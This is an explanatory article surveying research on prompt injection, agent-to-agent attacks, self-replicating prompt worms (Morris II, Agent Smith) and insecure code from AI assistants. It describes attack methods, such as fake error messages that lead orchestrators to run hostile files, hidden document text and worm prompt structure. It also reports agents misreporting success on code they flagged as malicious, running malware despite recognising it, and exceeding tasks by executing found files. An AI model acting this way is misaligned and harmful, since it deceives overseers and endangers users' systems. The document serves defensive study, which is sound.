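# Attacks between AI agents and security flaws in AI-written code

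## How agents read, act and hold credentials

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. A coding agent reads a repository of source code, writes changes to it and runs the code. Companies use agents to answer mail, look up records and produce software, and some run multi-agent systems, in which several agents pass each other tasks, results or shared notes. These uses have led to two kinds of security breach. In an agent-to-agent attack, one agent's output causes another agent to do something the attacker could not order it to do directly. In the second, slower kind, coding agents write flaws into programs, and an intruder finds the flaws after people have put the programs into use.

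*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that takes input from its environment, keeps state between turns, plans towards a goal, and changes its surroundings through tools or messages to other agents. The last ability matters most for security because an agent may act on a bad answer without waiting for a person, whereas a plain chatbot's bad answer has no effect until someone acts on it.

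### The agent loop

The model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, does the rest. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. Software turns the prompt into tokens, which are whole numbers standing for pieces of text, and the model produces more tokens in reply. The reply is either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a named tool with certain arguments. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle stops when the model produces a message for the user, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

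Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, gives an example in which a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The model requests each action and the harness carries it out, so the model never accesses the disk directly. The model first requests the test command, and the harness runs it and returns three failures. The model then requests two files and gets their contents. Next it requests an edit and another test run, which passes, and it tells the user that the tests now pass.

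The harness and its tools need permission from the systems they call. They usually hold it as an access token, a string that lets whoever holds it act as a given account. When an agent queries a database, the tool presents the token and the database checks whether that account may run that query. The database cannot check why the query was sent, so it treats a query the user wanted the same as one that originated in a stranger's email, and logs both under the same account name.

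Developers can put checks between the model's request and its execution. In Anthropic's toolkit, permission rules approve or block tools by name, and small programs called hooks can stop a tool call before it runs. These blocks work regardless of what the prompt contains, because ordinary code enforces them. But the checks can leave gaps. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which restricts file and network access, applies only to the shell tool that Codex supplies, so tools the user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. And a rule that lets an agent send email lets it send any email unless there is a more specific rule.

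Asking a person to approve each step gives limited protection. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, describe an approval screen that says "Update customer record" while the underlying call modifies a production database directly. They argue that when several agents are involved, no single screen shows the whole chain of calls. They drafted their list of threats with a generative model and had a specialist review it, so it describes plausible failures rather than recorded incidents.

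### Why a model can take data for an order

Prompt injection is the placing of text where a model will read it, so that the model follows it as an instruction. It is indirect when the text arrives in a document, web page or tool result, in which case the attacker needs no access to the AI system. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model follows that line even though the CV was supposed to be treated as data.

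In a December 2025 article, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection differs from SQL injection, to which security people often compare it. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into, say, a search box, and a badly written program pastes it into its own query, so the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the typed value separately, so that the database never interprets the value as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because they receive the instructions and the data, such as a CV, as one run of tokens, and all they do is predict the next token from the ones before.

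Every item in a Codex prompt is labelled with a role, and Bolin lists the roles in falling order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. Developers train models to respect such an order, but this produces only a learned tendency, and nothing enforces the order the way a database enforces the difference between a command and a value. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) used probes to measure whom a model internally takes to be speaking, and found that this depends more on how a passage sounds than on its label. Injected text that read like a user's request occupied the same internal region as real user text, even when it carried a tool's label. The degree of confusion, measured before the model began its reply, also predicted whether an attack would succeed. If they are right, better labels can only help up to a point.

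Models vary in how firmly they separate instructions from data, and this can be measured. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) proposed a formal definition of the separation for models that answer a single prompt, and a test that needs only the model's outputs. David C grants that training and clear marking of untrusted passages make injection harder. But he argues, with some hedging, that current models have no inherent distinction between instructions and data, so injection may never go away as SQL injection largely has. Whether or not he is right, some injected instructions will get through to agents running today, and the damage will depend on what the agent's accounts can do.

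### An office with two agents

In an invented example, a small lettings office runs two agents. The mail agent reads and replies to every email sent to the public address. Its account can read the inbox, send mail and put questions to the internal agent. The internal agent answers questions about tenants, and its account can query the tenant database, which includes bank details. A stranger has no account in the office and can only send an email.

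The stranger could obtain a tenant's bank details without stealing a password or breaking any software, by sending an email with text that the mail agent follows as an instruction. The mail agent asks the internal agent for the details, and the internal agent treats the request like any other from inside the office. It runs the query under its own token, which the database accepts, and returns the answer to the mail agent, which sends it out by email.

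Security engineers call the internal agent in this story a confused deputy, a program induced to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The mail agent was one too, but it had less authority to misuse. The idea is older than language models, and ordinary software also has the problem. The security guidance from Model Context Protocol (2025), a project that maintains a standard for connecting agents to tools, puts the confused deputy first in its list of attacks, in connection with proxy servers. David C adds that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable".

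The stranger has also achieved privilege escalation, which means gaining permissions beyond those first obtained. He started with the ability to send an email and ended with the use of a database account. Lateral movement means going from the first compromised system to others inside the same organisation, here from the mail agent to the database. The two often happen together, as they did here, but either can happen alone. If the mail agent found an administrator's password for its own mail server, the stranger could escalate his privileges without reaching another system. He could also move laterally without gaining higher privileges if the agent's ordinary account gave access to the office calendar. Defenders measure the time between an intruder's first access and first lateral movement, which they call the breakout time.

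Agents can save an intruder some work. Without them, an intruder would have to find the database, work out its query language and get an account. An agent already has the account and takes requests in plain English. Whether it would grant an intruder's request made through another agent depends on how much agents trust each other, which researchers tested in 2025.

David C reports a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. In the lettings office, the mail agent would lose access to the internal agent whenever it opened a stranger's email. This would stop the attack above, but it would also stop the mail agent from looking up a tenant's rent when the tenant writes in to ask, which may be the task the office bought it for.

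### How agents reach each other

The mail agent's question to another agent was a direct message, the most visible route between agents. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue from a survey of the literature that such a message can control the receiving agent as well as inform it. The receiving model reads the message as text in its prompt, like everything else, so a passage from a stranger's email may look like a deliberate request from another agent. Agents also forward and summarise each other's messages, which removes evidence of where a sentence came from.

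Agents can affect each other without exchanging messages when one writes to a shared store, such as a folder of files or a long-term memory, and another reads from it an hour or a month later. Chu describes how a document retrieved in a routine web search can corrupt an agent's memory and change its behaviour weeks later in an unrelated session. Claude Code, a coding agent, reads a project file of standing instructions and, according to Anthropic's documentation, inserts it again with every request. An agent with permission to edit that file can leave instructions for the next agent that works on the project, whether or not anyone intended this. Jing and colleagues add that the damage from a bad entry in shared memory is much harder to undo than it would be with a single agent.

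The last way one agent can reach another is through events in other software. Suppose an agent posts a comment on a code-hosting site where each new comment starts a workflow. The workflow launches a second agent, which reads the comment and acts with the workflow's own token. Neither agent addressed the other, and a diagram of the company's agents might not show a connection between them. Security depends on who is allowed to comment and what permissions the workflow starts with.

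Two protocols have standardised much of the traffic between agents and tools and between agents themselves. Agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to call tools and data sources. An MCP server lists what it offers, and the program that runs the model passes the model's calls to the server and returns the results. Agents use the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) to find each other and delegate tasks. An agent publishes a card describing what it can do and how to reach it, and another agent sends it a task and tracks the task until the result is ready.

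Anthropic launched MCP in November 2024. According to Olvera (2025), in *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world*, its designers meant it only to connect Claude's desktop app to local files and simple tools. Authentication came later. By July 2026, MCP's main development kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's own announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Google published A2A in April 2025. A year later, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported that more than 150 organisations supported it, though an organisation can support the protocol without using it. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the protocol treats the agent at the other end as opaque. The delegating agent sees the other agent's card, the state of the task and its output, but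 not the tools, memory or model that produced that output.

MCP sets security boundaries between programs. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host, the program that runs the model, responsible for consent and permissions, and states that no server should see the whole conversation or look into another server. The July 2026 revision also ties a client's credentials to the authority that issued them, so nobody can reuse them with a different one. These rules are sensible, but they don't solve the problem of the single run of tokens, because the host puts the results from all its servers into the model's prompt, where text from one server can influence a call to another. Jing and colleagues point out that even a tool's description can steer a model before the model uses the tool.

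Tokens and logs also make it hard to work out afterwards who asked for what. Jason Keirstead, of the security company Simbian, told Olvera that an account for a bot that does the same thing every day is very different from one for an agent whose actions vary with context. For a firm with 100,000 employees whose agents all call other systems, he thought tracing actions back to identities had become "a total disaster". Simbian sells security products, which is a reason to discount his claim somewhat, but the lettings office has the same problem on a small scale. Its database log names the internal agent, and the action can be traced from there to the stranger only if somebody has kept the messages between the two agents and the email that set them off.

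### Flaws in code, and how people count them

The flaws that coding agents write are mostly of old, familiar types, and security engineers already had names for them. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of specific known vulnerabilities, such as a hole in certain versions of a named product. A CWE is an entry in the public catalogue of types of software weakness, such as SQL injection (CWE-89) or the confused deputy (CWE-441). If a coding agent builds the lettings office a search page that inserts the visitor's text directly into a database query, the page has a CWE-89 weakness. The weakness will probably never get a CVE, because that catalogue mainly covers software that other people use, and only the office runs this page. Counts of CVEs therefore miss many of the flaws in code that agents write for private use.

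Researchers often use static analysis, which checks code without running it, to examine thousands of programs. An analyser might trace a visitor's words from a search box to a database call and raise a warning if nothing along the way makes them safe. This is quick and inexpensive, but it produces false alarms and tends to miss flaws that depend on what the program is meant to allow, such as whether one tenant may open another's lease. The number of warnings can therefore differ from the number of flaws an intruder could use, and somebody has to run the program and attack it to find out which flaws are exploitable.

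### Attack, rule-breaking and flawed code

Reports of "AI agent breaches" mix three situations that call for different evidence and remedies. In the lettings office, an outsider who wanted something attacked an agent by feeding it text. An investigator can look for that text, and the office can limit what the mail agent is allowed to do.

An agent can also break a rule with no attacker present. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early on may not survive. The agent could then lose a user's early instruction to leave the live database alone. Anthropic's documentation also says that when a permission rule denies a tool call, the model typically tries a different approach or reports that it can't proceed. Trying a different approach is useful when a file is missing, but it could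 lead the agent to work around a rule. A filter for injected text would not catch either problem, because no text was injected.

An agent can also write flawed software that someone later exploits. For example, a coding agent might build a search page with a flaw that lets an intruder attack it months later by typing a fragment of SQL into the search box. No agent needs to be running by then, and the intruder doesn't need to know that one wrote the code. This kind of attack can overlap with attacks on agents, since an outsider could plant text in a repository to make a coding agent write the vulnerability he wants.

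## Insecure code suggestions and self-replicating prompts in the laboratory, 2021 to 2024

Researchers ran the first experiments on both problems before agents were widely used. In 2021 they began counting the flaws in code that a language model suggested to programmers. In 2023 and 2024 they planted instructions where models would read them, and then tried to make one model pass an instruction to the next.

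### What Copilot suggested

GitHub, the code-hosting company, released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. Copilot read the file a programmer was editing and suggested lines to insert, but it was an assistant rather than an agent because the programmer decided whether to accept them. Its model, from OpenAI's Codex family, was trained on public GitHub code and produced the most likely continuation of the code before it. If programmers often write something unsafely, that continuation may be unsafe too.

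Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, measured how often Copilot wrote insecure code. They wrote 89 unfinished programs, each with a gap where a naive completion could introduce a particular weakness. In one, Copilot had to write the function that removes an email address from a subscription database, where a careless version allows SQL injection. They requested 25 completions of each program and discarded duplicates and any that would not compile. They checked the remaining 1,689 with CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, or by hand where CodeQL was unsuitable. About 40% contained the weakness being tested for.

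The largest part of the study covered 18 of the 25 weakness types that MITRE, the organisation that maintains the CWE catalogue, ranked as most dangerous in 2021. In this part, 44% of the programs were vulnerable. Copilot's top-ranked suggestion, which a novice is perhaps most likely to accept, was vulnerable in 24 of the 54 scenarios. C programs were vulnerable more often (50%) than Python programs (38%), but the rate varied more by type of weakness. Only 19% of the programs allowed cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs a visitor's input as code, but 60% allowed path traversal, in which a user reaches files outside the permitted folder. When a scenario involved storing passwords, Copilot often used MD5, a scrambling method that programmers once considered secure. Pearce and colleagues attribute this to old code in the training data.

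Pearce and colleagues also gave Copilot 17 slightly different versions of the same SQL task. In the unchanged version, 6 of 25 programs were vulnerable. When they added a safely written database function higher up in the file, none of 18 were, and when they added an unsafe one, 17 of 18 were. A comment asking for the code "in a secure manner" didn't help, as 10 of 25 programs were still vulnerable. The samples are small, and the researchers say they may not support statistical conclusions, but the difference between 0 and 17 out of 18 is unlikely to be due to chance.

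The 40% figure comes only from scenarios where a flaw was likely to come up, so it doesn't measure how much of Copilot's everyday output was insecure. The counting was also conservative. The researchers checked each program for only one weakness and gave unfinished code the benefit of the doubt, so some of the programs counted as safe probably had other flaws. They did not test whether the programs worked or whether an intruder could exploit the flaws. They also had no programmers fill the same gaps by hand, so the study could not show whether Copilot was worse than a person.

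*Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) repeated part of the experiment on a later version of Copilot. The share of insecure suggestions fell from 36.54% to 27.25%, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024).

### People with and without an assistant

A programmer can reject a bad suggestion, so the finished program also depends on the person. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, tested this by giving two groups the same tasks, one with an assistant that ran on Codex and one without. They recruited 54 people, mostly students, and assigned them to the groups at random, about two to one. After excluding those who quit or failed a screening question, they had 47 left, 33 with the assistant and 14 without. Everyone could search the web and had up to two hours. Two raters graded the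 answers to five short tasks. The researchers dropped a sixth task because its wording was too vague.

The share of answers with no security mistakes was as follows.

| Task | With assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files in one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
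| Format a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

On the database task, the assistant often pasted the user's values straight into the SQL query, and some participants copied the result unchanged. On the signing task, it tended to pick libraries that were described as insecure in their own documentation. One participant tested code that used such a library, found that it worked, and submitted it.

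On every task, people with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the control group rated theirs. Within the assistant group, people who wrote secure answers trusted the assistant less than people who wrote insecure ones. On the folder task, their average trust ratings were 1.5 and 4.0 respectively. Trust may not have caused the mistakes, since someone who already knows about a danger may both trust the assistant less and write safer code.

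The statistical evidence is weaker than the abstract's phrase "significantly less secure" suggests. Some individual comparisons were significant, such as the one for insecure encryption (p = 0.017). But when Perry and colleagues pooled all the tasks and controlled for programming experience, student status and security training, the assistant's effect was just above the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.056). None of the five separate regressions was significant after they corrected for multiple tests. The control group had only 14 people, so small discrepancies also matter. The text gives the group's rate of SQL injection flaws as 7%, or one person, while the table gives it as 21%, or three people. Most participants were undergraduates, so it's unclear how far the result applies to experienced developers.

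Sandoval and colleagues found a smaller effect in an experiment where people wrote C code. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* reports that participants with an assistant produced only about 10% more security bugs than those without. The two results may be compatible, because the C task was the only one in Perry and colleagues' study where the assistant did no clear harm.

*Using AI Assistants in Software Development* also describes a finding by the security researcher Lanyado that AI assistants sometimes recommended software packages that did not exist. An attacker could register an invented name, publish malicious code under it, and wait for developers to install it. This would be a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or tools they install from someone else.

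### Instructions in retrieved text

Researchers studying prompt injection at first assumed that the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which someone else plants instructions in text that the model retrieves. They compared letting a model process retrieved text to running a stranger's code on your computer.

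"Not What You've Signed Up For" (2023) demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, on code-completion tools and on applications built for the study. An attacker could put an instruction on a public web page for a search to retrieve, or email it to someone whose assistant reads their mail. The chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser could read the open page, and text on the page affected the model even when it was invisible to the user. For code-completion tools, an attacker could hide the instruction in a package that the programmer imports. The first instruction could also be a short one telling the model to fetch a longer one, which makes filtering harder.

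These demonstrations were qualitative examples, so they show that the attacks were possible but give little evidence of how often they would succeed. Greshake and colleagues also made a prediction, soon tested by other researchers, that an injected instruction could spread from user to user like a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. This could happen because an email client with a language model both reads and sends messages. They added that an injection could also spread if one application wrote it into a memory that other applications read.

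### Email assistants that pass on a prompt

In 2024 Cohen and colleagues built a worm named Morris II, after the Morris worm that spread across the internet in 1988. It is a self-replicating prompt, an injected instruction that makes each agent reading it pass it on. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks the prompt into three parts. The first is a jailbreak, meaning text that gets a model to ignore its developers' rules. The second tells the model to copy the whole prompt into its output, and the third is the harmful task, such as collecting private details.

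The attack used retrieval-augmented generation, a common design in which a program searches stored documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. An email assistant built this way stores every message it receives, and it may retrieve the poisoned message when it later drafts a reply. The model then follows the instruction in that message and writes a reply that contains both the instruction and private information from the mailbox. The recipient's assistant stores that reply, and the process can repeat without anyone clicking on anything.

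Cohen and colleagues tested this in a closed setting with 2,000 real messages from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose emails became public. In one configuration, about one in five messages from a compromised assistant compromised a new assistant. They also passed the prompt along a chain of 20 steps. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the prompt copied itself and did its harmful task almost every time. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the success rate fell to 64%. These figures come from a later revision of the study and describe a laboratory system, not a worm spreading through real users' email.

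A worm can spread to a growing number of assistants even if only one in five of its messages infects the recipient. If a compromised assistant sends ten messages to clean assistants before someone notices, it will infect two of them on average, and each of those may infect two more.

Email assistants usually belong to different people, but Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024) applied the idea within a single multi-agent system, where a malicious instruction spreads through the messages that agents send each other. In the lettings office described earlier, the stranger's email would reach the internal agent as an instruction to pass on, and then reach any agent that the internal agent wrote to. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) describes the result as a local weakness that becomes a failure of the whole system. In 2025, researchers more directly tested the separate question of how readily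 agents obey each other.

### One image and a million agents

The largest simulation used an image instead of text. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) created agents from LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads images as well as text. Each agent had a made-up personality, a record of its last three conversations and an album of ten images. In every round, the program paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose an image from its album and asked a question about it. The other answered and added the image to its own album, replacing the oldest one.

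The attacker put one adversarial image into an album. An adversarial image is a picture with small changes that make a model behave as the attacker chooses. Here the changes were either in a thin border or spread faintly over the pixels. The agent had to pick this image over the rest of the album whatever it was planning to say, and the image had to make both the agent asking and the agent answering produce a harmful sentence chosen in advance. Gu and colleagues calculated the changes using the internal workings of the model and 512 recorded conversations from a similar group of agents.

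With 256 agents, at least about 98% were producing the harmful sentence by round 24. Malicious instructions in plain text infected no agents, and neither did images with instructions written on them. Attacking the agents one at a time reached an eighth of them in 32 rounds. In another run, nearly all the agents produced a harmful function call, the kind of output a harness would execute, though the function was a harmless placeholder.

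Gu and colleagues then simulated about a million agents, which took eight large graphics processors nearly a month. By round 22, 96% were producing the harmful sentence. The paper's summary describes the attack as starting from a single agent, but in this run the researchers put the image into 1,024 albums to save computing time. Because the infection grows exponentially, starting from one agent would have added only about 14 rounds by their formula, under ideal conditions for the attacker.

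### When an infection persists

Gu and colleagues described the spread with an equation of the kind that epidemiologists use for diseases. It has these symbols:

- cₜ is the share of agents that carry the image at the start of round t.
- β is the chance that a carrier asking a question passes the image to a clean agent that answers.
- γ is the chance that a carrier recovers in a given round, for example because newer images push the bad one out of its album.
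- α is the chance that a carrier produces the harmful sentence in a given round.

If there are N agents, each round has N/2 pairs. The agent asking is a carrier with probability cₜ, and the agent answering is clean with probability 1 − cₜ. So a pair creates a new carrier with probability βcₜ(1 − cₜ). Multiplying by N/2 pairs and dividing by N agents gives the new carriers as a share of the whole, βcₜ(1 − cₜ)/2. In the same round a share γcₜ recovers. For a large number of agents, then:

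cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + βcₜ(1 − cₜ)/2 − γcₜ

The share that visibly misbehaves, pₜ = αcₜ, is smaller, sometimes much smaller. In some failed attacks with a narrower border, the image kept spreading from album to album but the agents stopped producing the exact sentence, so α fell while β stayed high.

To find the threshold, consider the start of an outbreak, when cₜ is close to zero and almost every agent is clean. Then 1 − cₜ is close to 1, and the share of carriers changes by about (β/2 − γ)cₜ each round. It grows only if β/2 is greater than γ, or

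β > 2γ

The factor of 2 is there because a carrier can infect others only when it asks, which is in half of the rounds. A carrier keeps the image for 1/γ rounds on average and succeeds with probability β each time it asks, so it infects about β/(2γ) others while nearly everyone is clean. The infection persists if that number is above 1.

Above the threshold, the share of carriers usually levels off below 100%. As more agents carry the image, fewer clean ones are left to infect, until new infections and recoveries balance. The share settles at c = 1 − 2γ/β, where β(1 − c)/2 equals γ. At or below the threshold, the infection dies out however many agents carried the image at the start.

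Gu and colleagues illustrate the equation with β = 0.8, γ = 0.1 and α = 0.95. Each early carrier then infects about 0.8/0.2 = 4 others before it recovers. If one agent in 1,000 carries the image, the share of carriers gains about 0.0004 and loses 0.0001 in the first round, rising 30% from 0.001 to about 0.0013. In the continuous version of the equation, half the agents are carriers after about 24 rounds. The share settles at 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 75%, and 0.95 × 75%, or about 71%, of all agents then produce the harmful sentence in any round. These figures are averages, and an outbreak that starts with a single carrier can end early by chance.

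With the same starting numbers, a filter that blocked half the transfers would cut β to 0.4, but half the agents would still end up as carriers. To stop the infection, the filter would have to block three-quarters of the transfers, bringing β down to 0.2. Alternatively, the defender could leave β alone and raise γ from 0.1 to 0.4 by clearing memories more often. Gu and colleagues sped up recovery by using albums of two images instead of ten. This slowed the spread, but by about round 23, 90% of the agents were infected at the same time. The researchers left open how to design a practical defence.

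### How real deployments differ

The equation assumes that any agent may meet any other, but agents in a company mostly communicate along fixed routes. An agent that reads messages but never writes any cannot pass the infection on, while one that hands out tasks to all the others could infect them in a single step. Two companies with the same β and γ could therefore have very different outbreaks.

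Most of the simulations also used copies of one model. When Gu and colleagues built half the agents on LLaVA and half on another open model, InstructBLIP, nearly all of both kinds still became infected. They had designed the image to work against both models, which they could do because both were open. An attacker can't inspect the internals of a commercial model, and would have to use an image made for a different model, which might not work.

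Real agents may also use memory differently from those in *Agent Smith*, each of which saved every image it received in its own album and later chose from it. Some real agents keep nothing between tasks, so an infection would end with the task. Others read from a shared store, where one poisoned entry could reach every agent that uses the store without any chain of conversations. A real company also has staff who may notice strange messages and shut the system down, so γ would not stay constant.

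For these reasons, the model is poor at predicting how fast an infection would spread through a particular company. The threshold is more useful to a defender because it compares how quickly agents infect each other with how quickly the company cleans them up, and that comparison makes sense in most networks even if the exact formula changes.

### What researchers believed by the end of 2024

By then, it was fairly well established that AI assistants often suggested insecure code. In a survey by the security company Snyk, 56.4% of software professionals said insecure suggestions were common. There was less agreement on how much harm these suggestions did once a person had reviewed the code. The main experiments had tested assistants that proposed code for people to accept. Larger measurements of AI-written code, including code from agents, came in 2025 and 2026.

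Researchers also knew that self-replicating prompts could work, at least in systems they had built for the purpose. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits Morris II with showing this, and describes a worm that spreads between production agent frameworks through files that the agents keep. Nobody had yet shown that a worm could work out a different way into each new machine. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) identifies this as the gap left by the email experiments, and reports a test in a contained network in which a worm running on its own language model adapted its attack to each new machine.

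## Agents that trust messages from other agents, 2025

Experiments in 2024 showed that email worms could spread when one assistant passed an instruction to the next, but not whether a model would do something for another agent that it would refuse to do for a person. Several groups tested this in 2025, first on agents that worked together inside one system and then on the protocols that connect agents from different organisations.

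A request can lose its suspicious features when one agent passes it to another. Suppose an email tells an agent to ignore its rules and run a program. If the agent has no tool for running programs, it may hand the job to an agent that does. The second agent has standing instructions to do what other agents ask, and it receives only a short instruction from inside the system, without the email or the odd wording that could have shown something was wrong.

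### Orchestrators that ran hostile code

In many multi-agent systems, an orchestrator agent divides the user's task among other agents and uses their reports to decide what to do next. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) found that a false report could make such a system run an attacker's program.

The attack begins when the user asks the system to open a file or web page that the attacker has prepared. The file-reading agent returns the contents, which look like an error message stating that the file is protected and must be run as a program before anyone can view it. The orchestrator treats this as information about the task and tells the code-running agent to run the file. The file-reading agent correctly reported what it found, but it became a confused deputy because the attacker's instruction reached the orchestrator as a report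 from a trusted agent. Orchestrators can't simply ignore errors, because much of their usefulness comes from responding to real ones.

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, and kept close to their default settings. They ran AutoGen with three ways of coordinating the agents, one of which, Round-Robin, has no orchestrator and gives the agents turns in a fixed order. The hostile program would have given the attacker remote control of the user's computer, so the researchers changed the code-running agent to write a harmless marker instead. They combined three styles of false error with two wordings of the user's request and ran every combination ten times. In the main test, a web page led the system to download the hostile file. It succeeded at these rates:

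| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper gives averages of 45% to 64% per system. Most of these are lower than the simple means of the rates in the table. For Round-Robin, for example, the paper gives 58%, but the simple mean is 77%. The reason for the difference is unclear.

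The researchers also had the user openly ask for the malicious program. GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it, but it ran the same kind of program in 58% to 90% of attempts when the request came through a web page and another agent. The Gemini models never refused the open request and carried it out about 40% of the time.

Triedman and colleagues' attack plants a false error message in a document, so it is an indirect prompt injection. Its new element is its target, the decision about which agent acts next. Three older prompt-injection templates had success rates of 0% or 1%, which the researchers take as evidence that they had found a different kind of attack, but three failed templates are weak evidence of what a better one could do.

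The success rate also depended on how the attack was delivered. A hostile file already on the computer worked 58% to 77% of the time, except in MetaGPT, where it worked 3% of the time. In AutoGen, a web page containing both the false error and the program worked about a fifth of the time, and a screenshot of the page worked about a third of the time.

Some systems ran the program even after one of their agents objected. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some, with a comment warning against running it, and the code-running agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent marked the code as malicious but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered the agent to run it. Another AutoGen system was asked only to describe a harmless file, but it also explored the folder, found one of the attack files and ran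 it.

### The same command by three routes

In July 2025, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues compared a request from another agent with other ways of delivering the same command in *The Dark Side of LLMs*. They tested 18 models: four from OpenAI, two from Anthropic, three from Google, three from Mistral, and six open models, including Llama 4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1. The command installed malware that gave the attacker remote access to a virtual machine. They counted an attempt as a success if the malware connected back to the attacker's machine.

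In the direct route, the attacker sent the command in a message to an agent that had a terminal, a tool for running any command on the machine. In the document route, the attacker hid the command in a document as tiny white text on a white background, and the agent retrieved the document in response to an innocent user's question. In the peer route, an agent without a terminal read the poisoned document and passed the command to an agent that had one.

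The researchers combined three versions of the command with two persuasive messages to make six prompts. They tried each prompt up to three times on every model and called a model vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. Of the 18 models, 17 (94.4%) were vulnerable to the direct route, 15 (83.3%) to the document route and all 18 to the peer route. The user usually still got a correct answer to the original question, so nothing looked wrong.

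The 100% is therefore a share of models, and it doesn't mean that every request from a peer succeeded. The detailed results give the number of prompts, out of six, that worked on each model. Some examples:

| Model | Direct | Document | Peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 3 | 4 |
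| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Across all 18 models, about 74% of the prompts worked when sent directly, 58% when placed in a document, and 81% when sent by a peer agent. The gap between direct and peer requests is fairly small overall because many models ran the command either way, but it is large for models that were good at refusing direct requests, such as Claude 4 Opus and Llama 4.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply weaker safety rules to other agents than to people, perhaps because developers mainly train them to handle requests from people. The experiment only partly supports this, because the peer route changed more than the sender. In the direct and document routes, the model saw the command with one of two persuasive messages. One used digits in place of letters, and the other demanded in capitals that the agent run the command without asking permission. Either might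 reveal an attack. In the peer route, the second agent saw only the command. It also had standing instructions to expect other agents to call on it to complete operations, and it had no other job. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed a person to send the command alone, or a peer to send it with a persuasive message.

The agents also had very little protection. They had instructions to work "efficiently and securely" but none on what to refuse, and the researchers left out stronger security prompts to test what the models would do without them. In the direct route, five models recognised the command as malicious and still ran it. The researchers call this pattern "capability implies permission", meaning that a model tends to treat any use of its tools as allowed.

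The researchers then gave three of the models, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a tool that could only check whether another computer was reachable. The direct and document routes still worked, because the models attached the attacker's command to the address they passed to the tool. The peer route failed on all three, because the second agent extracted the address and dropped the rest. When the researchers switched to a file-search tool that could also start other programs, the peer route worked again on all three. So the peer route was not always the most dangerous, and much depended on what the second agent's tool could do.

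It is unclear whether newer models are as easily led. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) ran related tests in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, but their agents used a small Llama 3 model from 2024. In a group chat, one agent was given a secret and told to keep it. It leaked the secret once, and the other two agents didn't repeat it. In an A2A system, a main agent delegated tasks to an agent with a secret key and to another that could read files. A single request for the key failed in all five runs, but repeating it up to 15 times worked in three of five. The file agent opened a sensitive settings file in two of five runs, and in all five when the user added that the file was safe. With so few runs, that difference could be chance, but the results show that instructions don't pass automatically from one agent to the next.

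### How an agent's description can win it the job

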